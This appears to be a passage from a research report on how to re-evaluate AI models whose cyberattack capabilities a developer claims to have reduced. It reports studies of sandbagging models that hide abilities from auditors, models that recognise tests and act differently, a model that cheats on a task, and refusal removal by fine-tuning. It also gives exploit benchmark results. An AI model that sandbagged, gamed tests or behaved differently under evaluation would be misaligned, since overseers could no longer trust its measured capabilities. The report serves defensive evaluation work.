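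The most reliable way to bring out a hidden ability is to show the model examples of someone succeeding at the task. Claims about novel cyberattacks are hard to test this way because no examples exist of attacks that haven't been invented yet. Evaluators can collect good examples of ordinary skills such as finding vulnerabilities, which is another reason to test those instead.

Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than unlearned models. Their strong behaviour was trained recently and is hidden by a simple rule, whereas unlearning might scatter or damage the capability it hides. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning, though all of them eventually unlocked. Recovering a password-locked ability is therefore a minimum standard for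 a relearning test.

### Auditing games

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a study in which the evaluators did not know. Sandbagging is a model's deliberate underperformance in a test. The study, led by the UK AI Security Institute, used password-locked models as a stand-in for models that sandbag, though password-locked models follow a trained rule and don't form a plan.

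A red team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers, and a blue team had to identify the two. In the first phase the blue team could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a sandbagger that imitated a smaller model across many subjects. The blue team was also 95% confident that another model, Yew, was sandbagging. Yew was an ordinary small model that the red team had padded to look bigger, so its poor scores reflected its actual ability.

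In the second phase, the blue team could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct example restored its full performance, and the blue team identified it as a sandbagger, but they still judged only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to train Oak, the other sandbagger, on the capture-the-flag exercises where it hid its ability. Oak failed these exercises when the prompt described its tools with the usual four-space indentation, and did better with two spaces. An evaluator could run many tests without trying two-space indentation.

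Later analysis showed that training on one example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training seems to have taught Oak something as well as unlocking it. Training also raised an honest model's score on a science test by 10 points. Fine-tuning was therefore much better at bringing out hidden ability than at proving that anyone had hidden it. Bringing out the ability matters more for a safety case, because the developer needs to know the model's highest plausible performance, whatever the reason for its low scores. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the task in the test, because training on other tasks failed to bring out Oak's hidden ability and training the models not to refuse had no effect on either sandbagger.

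Under the game's rules, the red team could not include an honest model whose scores had dropped by more than five points in preparation, because the organisers knew of no reliable way to verify that a model had really lost an ability. They had to assume it might be hiding the ability. A developer who reduces a model's cyber ability and then presents it for evaluation is offering the kind of model that this rule excluded. Taylor and colleagues also warn that shallow unlearning could accidentally cause sandbagging.

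The games covered one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier trial round, which is too few to estimate a general detection rate. The red team also trained the sandbaggers to fool evaluators. A model that hid its ability through its own reasoning might reveal this in that reasoning, or might resist fine-tuning in ways these models did not.

### Does it matter if the ability can come back?

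The difference between removal and suppression clearly matters if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model and recover a suppressed ability with a few minutes of computing. Someone who steals the weights can do the same. In both cases, the model's score after a strong relearning test is a much better guide to the danger than its score before the test.

The need for removal is less clear when outsiders can reach a model only through prompts. Deeb and Roger concede that safety does not strictly require removal, since making the information very hard to get may be enough. Che and colleagues' results give this some support, because the rerouted model stayed close to chance under the five prompt attacks they tried. A developer who controls access might reasonably prefer that model to one that lost useful abilities in a more thorough removal.

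Evaluators can't try every prompt, but Che and colleagues argue that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of their 65 models, and at least as well as a secret prompt attack from the AI Security Institute on 60. These models were all derived from one small Llama model, so the relationship may not hold elsewhere. The estimate can also be far too cautious, as it was for rerouting. But the prefixes that Łucki and colleagues found show that the right prompt can sometimes recover much of the capability, although the researchers needed the model's weights to find them.

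Deeb and Roger's method has a more basic limit for cyber risk. It needs facts that reveal nothing about each other, so they say it can't test whether a skill such as coding has been unlearned. Practice at finding one kind of flaw helps a model find others, so a rise in score after fine-tuning could always be new learning. To test for a hacking skill, the evaluator again needs a control model that never learned to hack but is otherwise as good a programmer, and such a model may be very hard to build.

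Many developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, which puts customers in much the same position as someone with the weights. Developers could screen customers' data for hacking material, but the screen would miss some of the data used in an attack if harmless text from a neighbouring subject can restore what unlearning hid, and biology text can restore cyber knowledge.

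## How should the re-evaluation be designed, and how much evidence is enough?

A relearning test shows whether an ability is still in the weights. Before deploying the changed model, the developer also has to show how much harm someone could do with it. A sound re-evaluation has six steps:

1. Before changing the model, write down which scores would be too dangerous.
2. Test the original and the changed model on the same tasks, with equal effort to get the best from each.
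3. Switch off refusals, classifiers and other safeguards for these tests.
4. Base the final result on tasks that the developer did not see while modifying the model.
5. Measure what else the model has lost.
6. Have outsiders repeat the most important tests.

OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models is a detailed public example of several of these steps, although OpenAI was preparing a new release rather than repairing a safety case.

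### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, knowing that it could not reverse the release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible. It assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

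The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained it on biology with a web browser and on cybersecurity with a terminal. The cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, and the team blocked websites that carried the solutions. They used Cybench, a public set of such challenges, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

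In biology, they compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals. In cybersecurity, they compared it only with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its risk framework at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. A model weaker than o3 should therefore also be below High.

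In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of the four main tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally level with the open-weight models or slightly ahead. In cybersecurity, the extra training seemed to help a little on the professional challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. Other methods, such as fine-tuning on worked solutions, added at most four points. On five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must chain several steps together, every model scored zero without hints. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either area.

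OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining mix by about half, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but halving the data does not seem to have reduced the capability much. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by further pretraining the model on the filtered documents, which they did not try. A developer who responds to a defeater by filtering data would need to test that attack.

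### Thresholds come first

Goemans and colleagues want thresholds to be based on human scores. To measure uplift, testers could give the exercises to an engineer with no security training and to a junior security professional, each with only a search engine, and set the threshold at the professional's score. Goemans and colleagues recommend a more conservative threshold when the developer cannot be sure that its testers know every technique, so that a better one found elsewhere does not immediately make the model dangerous.

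A developer that sets the threshold after seeing the new scores can place it just above them. Even a threshold set in advance is hard to trust if outsiders cannot see it. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the methods of the gpt-oss study and asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. As a compromise, METR suggests that developers whose tests change often give outside reviewers the concrete thresholds before each evaluation.

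This mattered because the classification seemed to depend heavily on one test. OpenAI's o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR asked for extra checks on it, and an earlier version turned out to have overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the test and reran all the models.

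### Equal effort, with the safeguards off

Evaluators should search separately for the prompts and tools that work best on each model, with the same time, staff and computing power for each. If they reuse the prompts that suited the original model, the changed model may look weaker than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that prompts chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on others. That study concerned a different ability, but the same thing could easily happen after unlearning, which changes how a model responds to particular words.

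Goemans and colleagues would continue the search until testers see no more spurious failures and further work brings little improvement. Wallace and colleagues could not put equal effort into every model, and fine-tuned only gpt-oss. This imbalance was cautious in their study because it made gpt-oss look stronger compared with its rivals. In a re-evaluation, putting less effort into the changed model than the original would make the reduction in capability look larger than it is.

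The original model also has to succeed at the tasks fairly often. For example, o3 scored zero on the five cyber ranges without hints. If a developer had then reduced its cyber ability and repeated the test, it would have scored zero whether or not the reduction had worked.

Refusals can hide an ability completely. On one biology test with long written answers, the released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused, so removing refusals made no difference. Evaluators can't know in advance whether refusals are hiding an ability, so METR asked OpenAI to report how many failures were refusals and how many came from lack of ability.

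### Why the final tasks must be new

A developer needs some hacking exercises to guide the model's training and different ones to show that the training worked. If the developer keeps adjusting the training until the model fails forty exercises, those failures don't show whether the model has lost the skill or has only learned to fail on exercises like those.

The three-way split of tasks in the gpt-oss study suits this purpose well. The developer uses one group to guide the changes, another to decide when to stop, and the last to measure the result. The last group should also contain different kinds of tasks from the first two. If those were capture-the-flag puzzles, the last group could include tasks based on known flaws in real software, since the model may have become worse only at puzzles.

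If the changed model does too well on a reserved set and the developer adjusts the training in response, that set has influenced the modification and can no longer be used for the final result. A developer who expects several rounds therefore needs several sealed sets, preferably held by someone else.

A developer who picks the lowest-scoring of several modified versions of a model and reports that score will tend to underestimate how capable the version is. Suppose ten versions can each solve 10% of all hacking tasks, and the developer tests each one on fifty tasks. By luck, some will solve more than five and some fewer, and the lowest of the ten scores will average about 4%. On fifty fresh tasks, the version with that score would solve about five. The bias grows with the number of versions tested.

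*EvalDetectBench* addresses the same problem in choosing up to five questions from a list of twenty, which allows 21,699 combinations. It searches for the best combination on a fifth of its data, and checks the method by measuring how the winning combinations perform on data outside that fifth. A developer choosing between modified models can do the same.

Evaluators may also have incentives to pick tasks the model does badly on, for instance because the company wants to deploy it, and Goemans and colleagues list this as a defeater. A team may bias the selection unintentionally, by looking hard for faults in the few tasks the changed model still solves, and finding some, without looking as hard at the others. Writing the exclusion rules beforehand would help.

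### What else the model has lost

Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw in the cyber tests had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long its tools would take, sent them badly formatted commands, or abandoned promising approaches too early. A clumsy modification could lower a cyber score by making these general problems worse. The developer might then report a loss of hacking skill, even though an attacker could recover much of the lost performance with better surrounding software.

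Evaluators can check whether the further training damaged the model's general abilities by giving the original and retrained models long programming tasks that use the same tools as the cyber tests but don't involve security. If those scores fall as much as the cyber scores, the training probably did cause general damage. Evaluators should also test defensive work, such as fixing a known flaw, and check that the retrained model still refuses dangerous requests on other subjects, because the training may have weakened its refusals. The developer should set limits for these losses at the start, or it may accept a worse model because it has already spent months on the work.

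### What outsiders can check

Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company try to find flaws in a safety case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Outsiders should ideally write the final tasks, choose their own prompts and have permission to fine-tune the changed model. If they only review the developer's results, they will share most of the developer's mistakes.

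METR's review of gpt-oss was much narrower than that. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because the two counted a partly adopted item differently. The review did improve the study, as the repair to ProtocolQA shows. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft. The comparison concerned OpenAI's criteria for its thresholds.

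Outsiders have since gained more access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, to assess its work from inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing the company's internal alignment tests. Another assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also let Apollo explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The blogger argues that these arrangements still fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

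These first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, not whether a developer has reduced a capability. But the same kind of access would suit a re-evaluation, because OpenAI says assessors can receive training data and model checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training). An outsider with checkpoints from before and after the change could repeat the whole comparison.

### What sixty failures can rule out

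Suppose the changed model makes 60 attempts at a hacking task and fails every time. Its true success rate may be zero, but it may also be small enough that 60 attempts were too few to reveal it. If the rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{60}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

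The test rules out success rates above about 4.9% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives a quick approximation of this limit.

A rate of 4.9% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. The chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts at that rate is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.049)^{50} \approx 0.92$$

This is the worst case that the test does not rule out, and the real danger may be far smaller. The worst case improves slowly as the developer runs more tests (see table).

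| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of a success in 50 attempts at that rate | Chance in 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% | 78% |
| 2,920 | 0.1% | 5% | 40% |

How much evidence is enough depends on how often attackers can try and how bad one success would be. A developer who wants to keep the chance of any success in 50 attempts at or below 5% needs about 2,920 test attempts, all of which fail. That is feasible for a task that takes a few minutes. If a single success would be catastrophic and thousands of people have access, no realistic number of tests would be enough on its own, and the developer would need other evidence, such as a record of what it left out of the training data.

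The required confidence also depends on how many other claims the safety case combines. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a small part of the cyber argument, with seven components, needs about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. They mean degree of belief, which is not quite the same as statistical confidence, but the comparison is still useful. At the 99.3% level, sixty failures rule out only success rates above 7.9%, and the developer would need about 100 failures to bring that bound back down to 4.9%.

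These bounds also assume that the developer chose the model before running the test. If the developer tries 20 versions, each with a true success rate of 5%, there is a 61% chance that at least one will fail all 60 attempts. Those 60 failures would then be weak evidence that the chosen version has a low success rate, and the developer would have to test it again.

### Correlated attempts and missing tasks

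Sixty attempts are often ten attempts at each of six tasks. If the model lacks the knowledge for one task, it will probably fail all ten attempts, so the last nine add little information. A common approximation for the number of independent attempts that the test is worth is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of attempts, $m$ is the number per task, and $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With a correlation of 0.5, the 60 attempts provide about as much evidence as 11 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to roughly 24%. If all ten attempts at a task always end the same way, the developer has effectively run only six tests, and the bound is 39%. One attempt at each of 60 different tasks would provide much better evidence.

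Correlation makes repeated attempts less useful to the attacker as well. Wallace and colleagues modelled this when they estimated how often their model would have to retry the professional challenges:

$$\text{share solved after } k \text{ attempts} = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, the attempts are independent, and a smaller value means each retry adds less. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, 50 attempts would count as about seven independent ones, and a success rate of 4.9% per attempt would give the attacker a 30% chance of success instead of 92%. They estimated from their own data that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the challenges. They point out that hundreds of attempts may be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine, but would probably deter an intruder trying to stay hidden in a live system.

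A developer should not rely much on correlation between attempts at the same target for protection, because an attacker who keeps failing against one target can move to another.

The bounds also don't cover kinds of task that are missing from the test. The challenges that OpenAI used for training covered cryptography well but included no real-world zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Suppose a test suite represents 90% of what attackers might try, and the model fails 60 independent attempts drawn from it. If the model always succeeds at the missing 10%, its overall success rate could be as high as 14%. More attempts from the same suite could never bring that upper bound below 10%. For novel cyberattacks, nobody can estimate the missing share.

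### When the model recognises a test

Test results may also fail to carry over to real use because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* measured this by showing 12 models 746 records of past sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test session as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family scored highest. In response to one of the questions, Claude Opus 4.6 identified nearly all the sessions from Cybench as tests.

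Because the researchers asked directly, these scores are closer to an upper limit on awareness than to a measure of what models notice unprompted. Reading a model's reasoning can underestimate awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that activations differed between test prompts and ordinary prompts in all six open-weight models they examined. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test. The difference in activations may partly reflect subject matter, since the test prompts included school mathematics and the ordinary ones came from real conversations. Even so, the lack of any mention in the written reasoning is weak evidence that a model has not noticed a test.

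A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. In the test, an agent had to respect a warning it came across while working. All six models behaved worse in the test, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect they are being tested. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

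The model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to explain much of this. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it treated the warning as one of them. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompt. Telling the model only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions. The test and real situations were only approximately matched, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

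*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, which used one task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that mentioning an evaluation is not enough.

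An inability argument has to show what a model cannot do, but all this evidence is about how models choose to behave. Fine-tuning is the best available check for sandbagging, but a model whose capability has been reduced could behave differently in tests than in real use even if it isn't sandbagging. If the developer trained it to fail on text that resembles hacking exercises, it might fail on anything that looks like an exercise and still be able to hack a real company's network.

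An evaluator could test for this by disguising some of the tasks as ordinary work, or by stating different purposes for the same task, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the changed model's score varies much more than the original's, its failures depend on how the task is presented. Evaluators will need to update the disguises regularly. According to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and inconsistent responses from simulated tools can expose even simulations built from real conversations.

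### Short tests and long attacks

A serious intrusion can take dozens of steps, but most tests involve only a few. In a post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI recommends that tests match the length and variety of real runs. The company had paused internal use of one such model after a series of incidents and built new tests based on them.

Small differences on short tasks can become very large over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and one failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time would complete the attack about 55% of the time. If the developer reduced the success rate at each step to 90%, the model would complete the attack only about 4% of the time, but short tests would show a drop of just eight percentage points. Conversely, a model that fails a long test because of one difficult step may become dangerous as soon as someone improves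 that step.

Real attacks tolerate more mistakes than this calculation assumes, because a model can often notice a mistake and try again, and a person can help. In the cyber ranges, models that scored zero without help did better with hints, and a skilled attacker could supply similar ones. A model that fails to complete an attack alone may therefore still offer uplift, so the re-evaluation should include runs in which a person helps the model past the steps where it gets stuck.

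Long tests are also expensive, which makes the statistical problem worse. A developer might be able to run thousands of short exercises but only 60 attempts at a simulated intrusion that takes several days. The short exercises would measure individual skills precisely, but only the intrusions would test the whole attack. Even if all 60 attempts failed, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 5%. A reasonable compromise is to use many short exercises for the individual skills and spend the remaining budget on as many different long attacks as possible, with few repetitions of each.

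## Can cyberattack ability be singled out, and what have developers achieved?

Every method of reducing a capability needs examples, whether to filter training data, unlearn a subject or test the result. Nobody has examples of novel cyberattacks, because an attack is no longer novel once someone has written it down.

An attack that exploits a newly discovered software flaw is not necessarily a new kind of attack. If a model finds an unknown error in a web browser and exploits it with a familiar technique, the attack still seems to count as conventional in the template by Goemans and colleagues, because people already understand the technique. Tests that use new flaws therefore provide evidence mainly about C2.1, the claim about conventional attacks. They provide evidence about C2.2, the claim about novel attacks, only if novel attacks depend on the same skills.

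Inventiveness would be an even worse target for removal. A model probably devises new attacks using much the same ability it uses to devise mathematical proofs or redesign databases, so a developer could hardly remove that ability and still have a useful model.

### Which skills could a developer reduce?

A developer can instead reduce the ordinary skills that most attacks require: finding flaws in software, exploiting them and planning a long operation. All of these skills overlap with legitimate work, some more than others.

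Finding flaws is the cyberattack skill that overlaps most with programming. A model that reviews code, or works out why a program keeps crashing, looks for many of the same mistakes that an attacker looks for.

Planning is about as hard to separate. CyScenarioBench, a test from the security firm Irregular, simulates whole attack campaigns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, lists the weaknesses that CyScenarioBench exposes: models lose track of the context, take the wrong branch of a plan, pursue dead ends and troubleshoot badly. A model with these weaknesses would be just as bad at building software over several days.

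Exploitation, which means turning a flaw into a working break-in, is the most promising target because fewer people have an honest reason to do it. Security staff do write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and companies hire penetration testers to attack their own systems. But a model that had lost only this skill could still review code, repair known flaws and write secure software.

A model like that might still be dangerous. It could list flaws for an attacker, who could write the exploits with another tool. An attack that deceives people or other AI systems might not need a software flaw.

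### What defenders would lose

Anthropic's filter rules illustrate how closely cyberattack and defence are mixed. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 sorts cyber requests into three groups. Prohibited uses, such as developing computer worms, almost never have a harmless purpose. High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, have some harmless purposes but could do serious damage. Anthropic blocks both by default. It allows the remaining dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities, because they often have harmless purposes.

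For Opus 5, a stronger model, Anthropic divided the last group again. Anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, which programmers write. The filter blocks the same search in compiled binaries, which computers run, because attackers often have only the binary. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi points out that this favours companies that publish only binaries.

A filter can make a distinction like this because it examines each request. Training the distinction into a model's abilities would be much harder, since a model that understands flaws in source code probably has most of the knowledge it needs to find them in a binary.

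Developers can also exempt some users from a filter. Anthropic lifts some of its blocks for security professionals who apply to its Cyber Verification Program. But reducing the model's ability reduces it for everyone who uses that model, including the people who defend hospitals and banks.

Defenders could lose a lot if this skill were reduced. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that his team had spent the year hardening Firefox with successive Claude models. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, roughly doubled its predecessor's results, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also cites an unnamed security firm's report that every other frontier model it had tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Satisfied customers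 are not a neutral sample, but their examples suggest that a less skilled model would have missed bugs that someone else could then have found.

Exemptions help only defenders who apply for them in time. thezvi was surprised that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had apparently responded to an incident using only the ordinary commercial version of Claude, without applying for an exemption.

### Claude Opus 4.7

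Anthropic has come closest to reporting a deliberate reduction in a commercial model's cyber ability. In April 2026 it announced that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and test new cyber safeguards on weaker models first. A week later it released the first of those weaker models, Claude Opus 4.7. In the release announcement, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other abilities.

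This statement is cautious, since Anthropic did not describe the methods in the announcement or claim that they had worked. The press was less careful. Bathgate's headline in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* was that Anthropic had "toned down" the model's cyber uses.

The table compares Opus 4.7 with the models before and after it. The Cybench results and the Opus 4.6 figures come from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's summary of the Opus 4.7 system card. The other figures come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 and are for the models without safeguards.

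| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: hacking puzzles solved | 96% | 96% | not tested | 100% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 74% | 73% | 79% | 83% |
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a complete exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 71% |
| ExploitBench: average steps towards an exploit, out of 16 | no figure | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.9 |

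Opus 4.7 was noticeably better than Opus 4.6 at difficult programming but no better at reproducing known flaws. Since the two skills overlap, this could be a sign that the reduction worked. Cybench provides little evidence because a model that already solves 96% of the puzzles has almost no room to improve.

On the Firefox test, by contrast, Opus 4.7 was considerably better than Opus 4.6 at the early stages of exploitation. The rate of partial success, which means gaining some control over the program without completing the exploit, rose from 22.8% for Opus 4.6 to 45.2% for Opus 4.7, according to thezvi. Anthropic's later card gives 35.2% for Opus 4.7, which is still well above the Opus 4.6 rate. The reason for the difference between the two Opus 4.7 figures is unclear.

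Another rough check is to compare the models' cyber scores with their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability. On a set of eleven tests, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3, so the first increase was half as large as the second. If cyber ability followed general ability, the cyber scores should rise in about the same proportion. By that standard, Opus 4.7's CyberGym score is about 3.5 points too low, which fits a reduction, but its ExploitBench score is slightly too high, which doesn't. The check assumes a straight-line relationship and that Anthropic did not also try to reduce the cyber ability of Opus 4.8.

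On the hardest cyber tasks of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Opus 4.7 had an average success rate of 48.6%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%, so in outside testing, too, Opus 4.7 was not especially weak for a leading model of the time.

There is no known comparison of Opus 4.7 with and without the intervention, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview comes from the intervention and how much from Opus 4.7 being less capable in general. The intervention's effect could be large or zero.

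### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks, and it attributes whatever cyber skill the model has to general improvements. This resembles leaving dangerous tasks out of reinforcement learning, although Anthropic doesn't present it as a way to reduce a capability.

Anthropic ran five cyber tests itself, all with the safeguards switched off. Its figures are for the final version of the model unless it notes otherwise. The table gives the results of four of the tests.

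| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

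OSS-Fuzz most clearly separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It has about 830 targets across 228 open-source projects. For each target, the model gets a starting point but no hint about where the flaw is. It must find a flaw, then build as much of an exploit as it can. Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but completed less than a third as many exploits.

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but substantially worse at exploiting them. If so, a model can be good at one skill without being equally good at the other, which is encouraging for a developer who wants to reduce only exploitation. But the test may be too limited to show which model is best at finding flaws. Mythos Preview, an older model, scored on 76.7% of the same kind of targets, so three strong models all fall between 76% and 80%, and the remaining targets may be too hard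 for any of them.

Anthropic draws the same conclusion from the Firefox test, but the test gives that conclusion less support. The model receives crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. It must choose a promising one and build an exploit from it, so even partial success measures an early stage of exploitation.

The gap in exploitation also varies by benchmark. Opus 5 produced 31% as many complete exploits as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, 59% on Firefox and 75% on ExploitBench. ExploitBench helps the model a lot by giving it a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it. Each model had 410 attempts (41 flaws, five trials per flaw and two versions of the test), so 99 exploits is a success rate of about 24%. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.5% of its attempts.

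The fifth test, ExploitGym, has 869 known flaws in real software. According to thezvi, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours for each flaw, but fell behind when they had six. These results call for some caution because the model under test also judged whether its exploit had used the intended flaw.

### The institute's network tests

AISI tested Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, or simulated networks, and its results do not fully agree with Anthropic's. The institute judged Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview to be similarly capable of attacking small business networks with weak security, once the models have access.

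| Range | Result for Opus 5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", a business network | Completed in 8 of 10 attempts | Similar to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview |
| "Doing Life", a similar network with basic defences | Reached step 22 of 23 at best | One step further than any earlier model, but fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview |
| "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system | Reached 3 of 5 goals at best | More steps on average than Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to complete it (in 3 of 10 attempts) |

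The institute tested early versions of Opus 5, while Anthropic's figures describe the final one. Anthropic reproduces the institute's findings without stating whether the safeguards were on. Any that were on can't have blocked the model often, since it completed a network attack eight times in ten.

The disagreement most likely arises because the institute builds the ranges with common weaknesses, such as outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. An intruder can probably get through such a network without developing a difficult exploit, so it may hardly matter there that Opus 5 is worse at this than Mythos 5.

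This is a problem for a developer who plans to reduce only a model's exploitation skill. The model could do much worse on exploit tests and still be just as able to break into a poorly defended company. The re-evaluation would have to include whole attacks on realistic networks, even if the developer had tried to reduce only that skill.

The ranges are easier than real networks in some respects, because they are small, nobody defends them, and the model starts with a foothold and a goal. But the institute thinks that models would do better with more than the 100 million tokens it allowed for each attempt, and Anthropic did not use special software to raise the ExploitBench scores. All these results are therefore better read as minimum estimates of the model's ability.

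### Why did the skill rise anyway?

Between April and July 2026, the share of Firefox attempts in which Anthropic's newest Opus model built a complete exploit rose from 1.2% to 52.4%. If Anthropic is right about the cause, most of that rise came from training meant to improve other abilities. A developer therefore cannot expect a model to be poor at cyberattacks just because nobody trained it on them. A record of the tasks left out of training would also be weak evidence that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks, at least if the model is very good at programming.

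Opus 5 might have been even more capable at cyberattacks if its training had included cyber tasks, but no one has published a copy trained that way for comparison. Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 on many tests of general ability and ahead on some, yet Mythos 5 was clearly better at completing exploits. Specialised training could explain the gap, but so could other differences between the models, such as their size.

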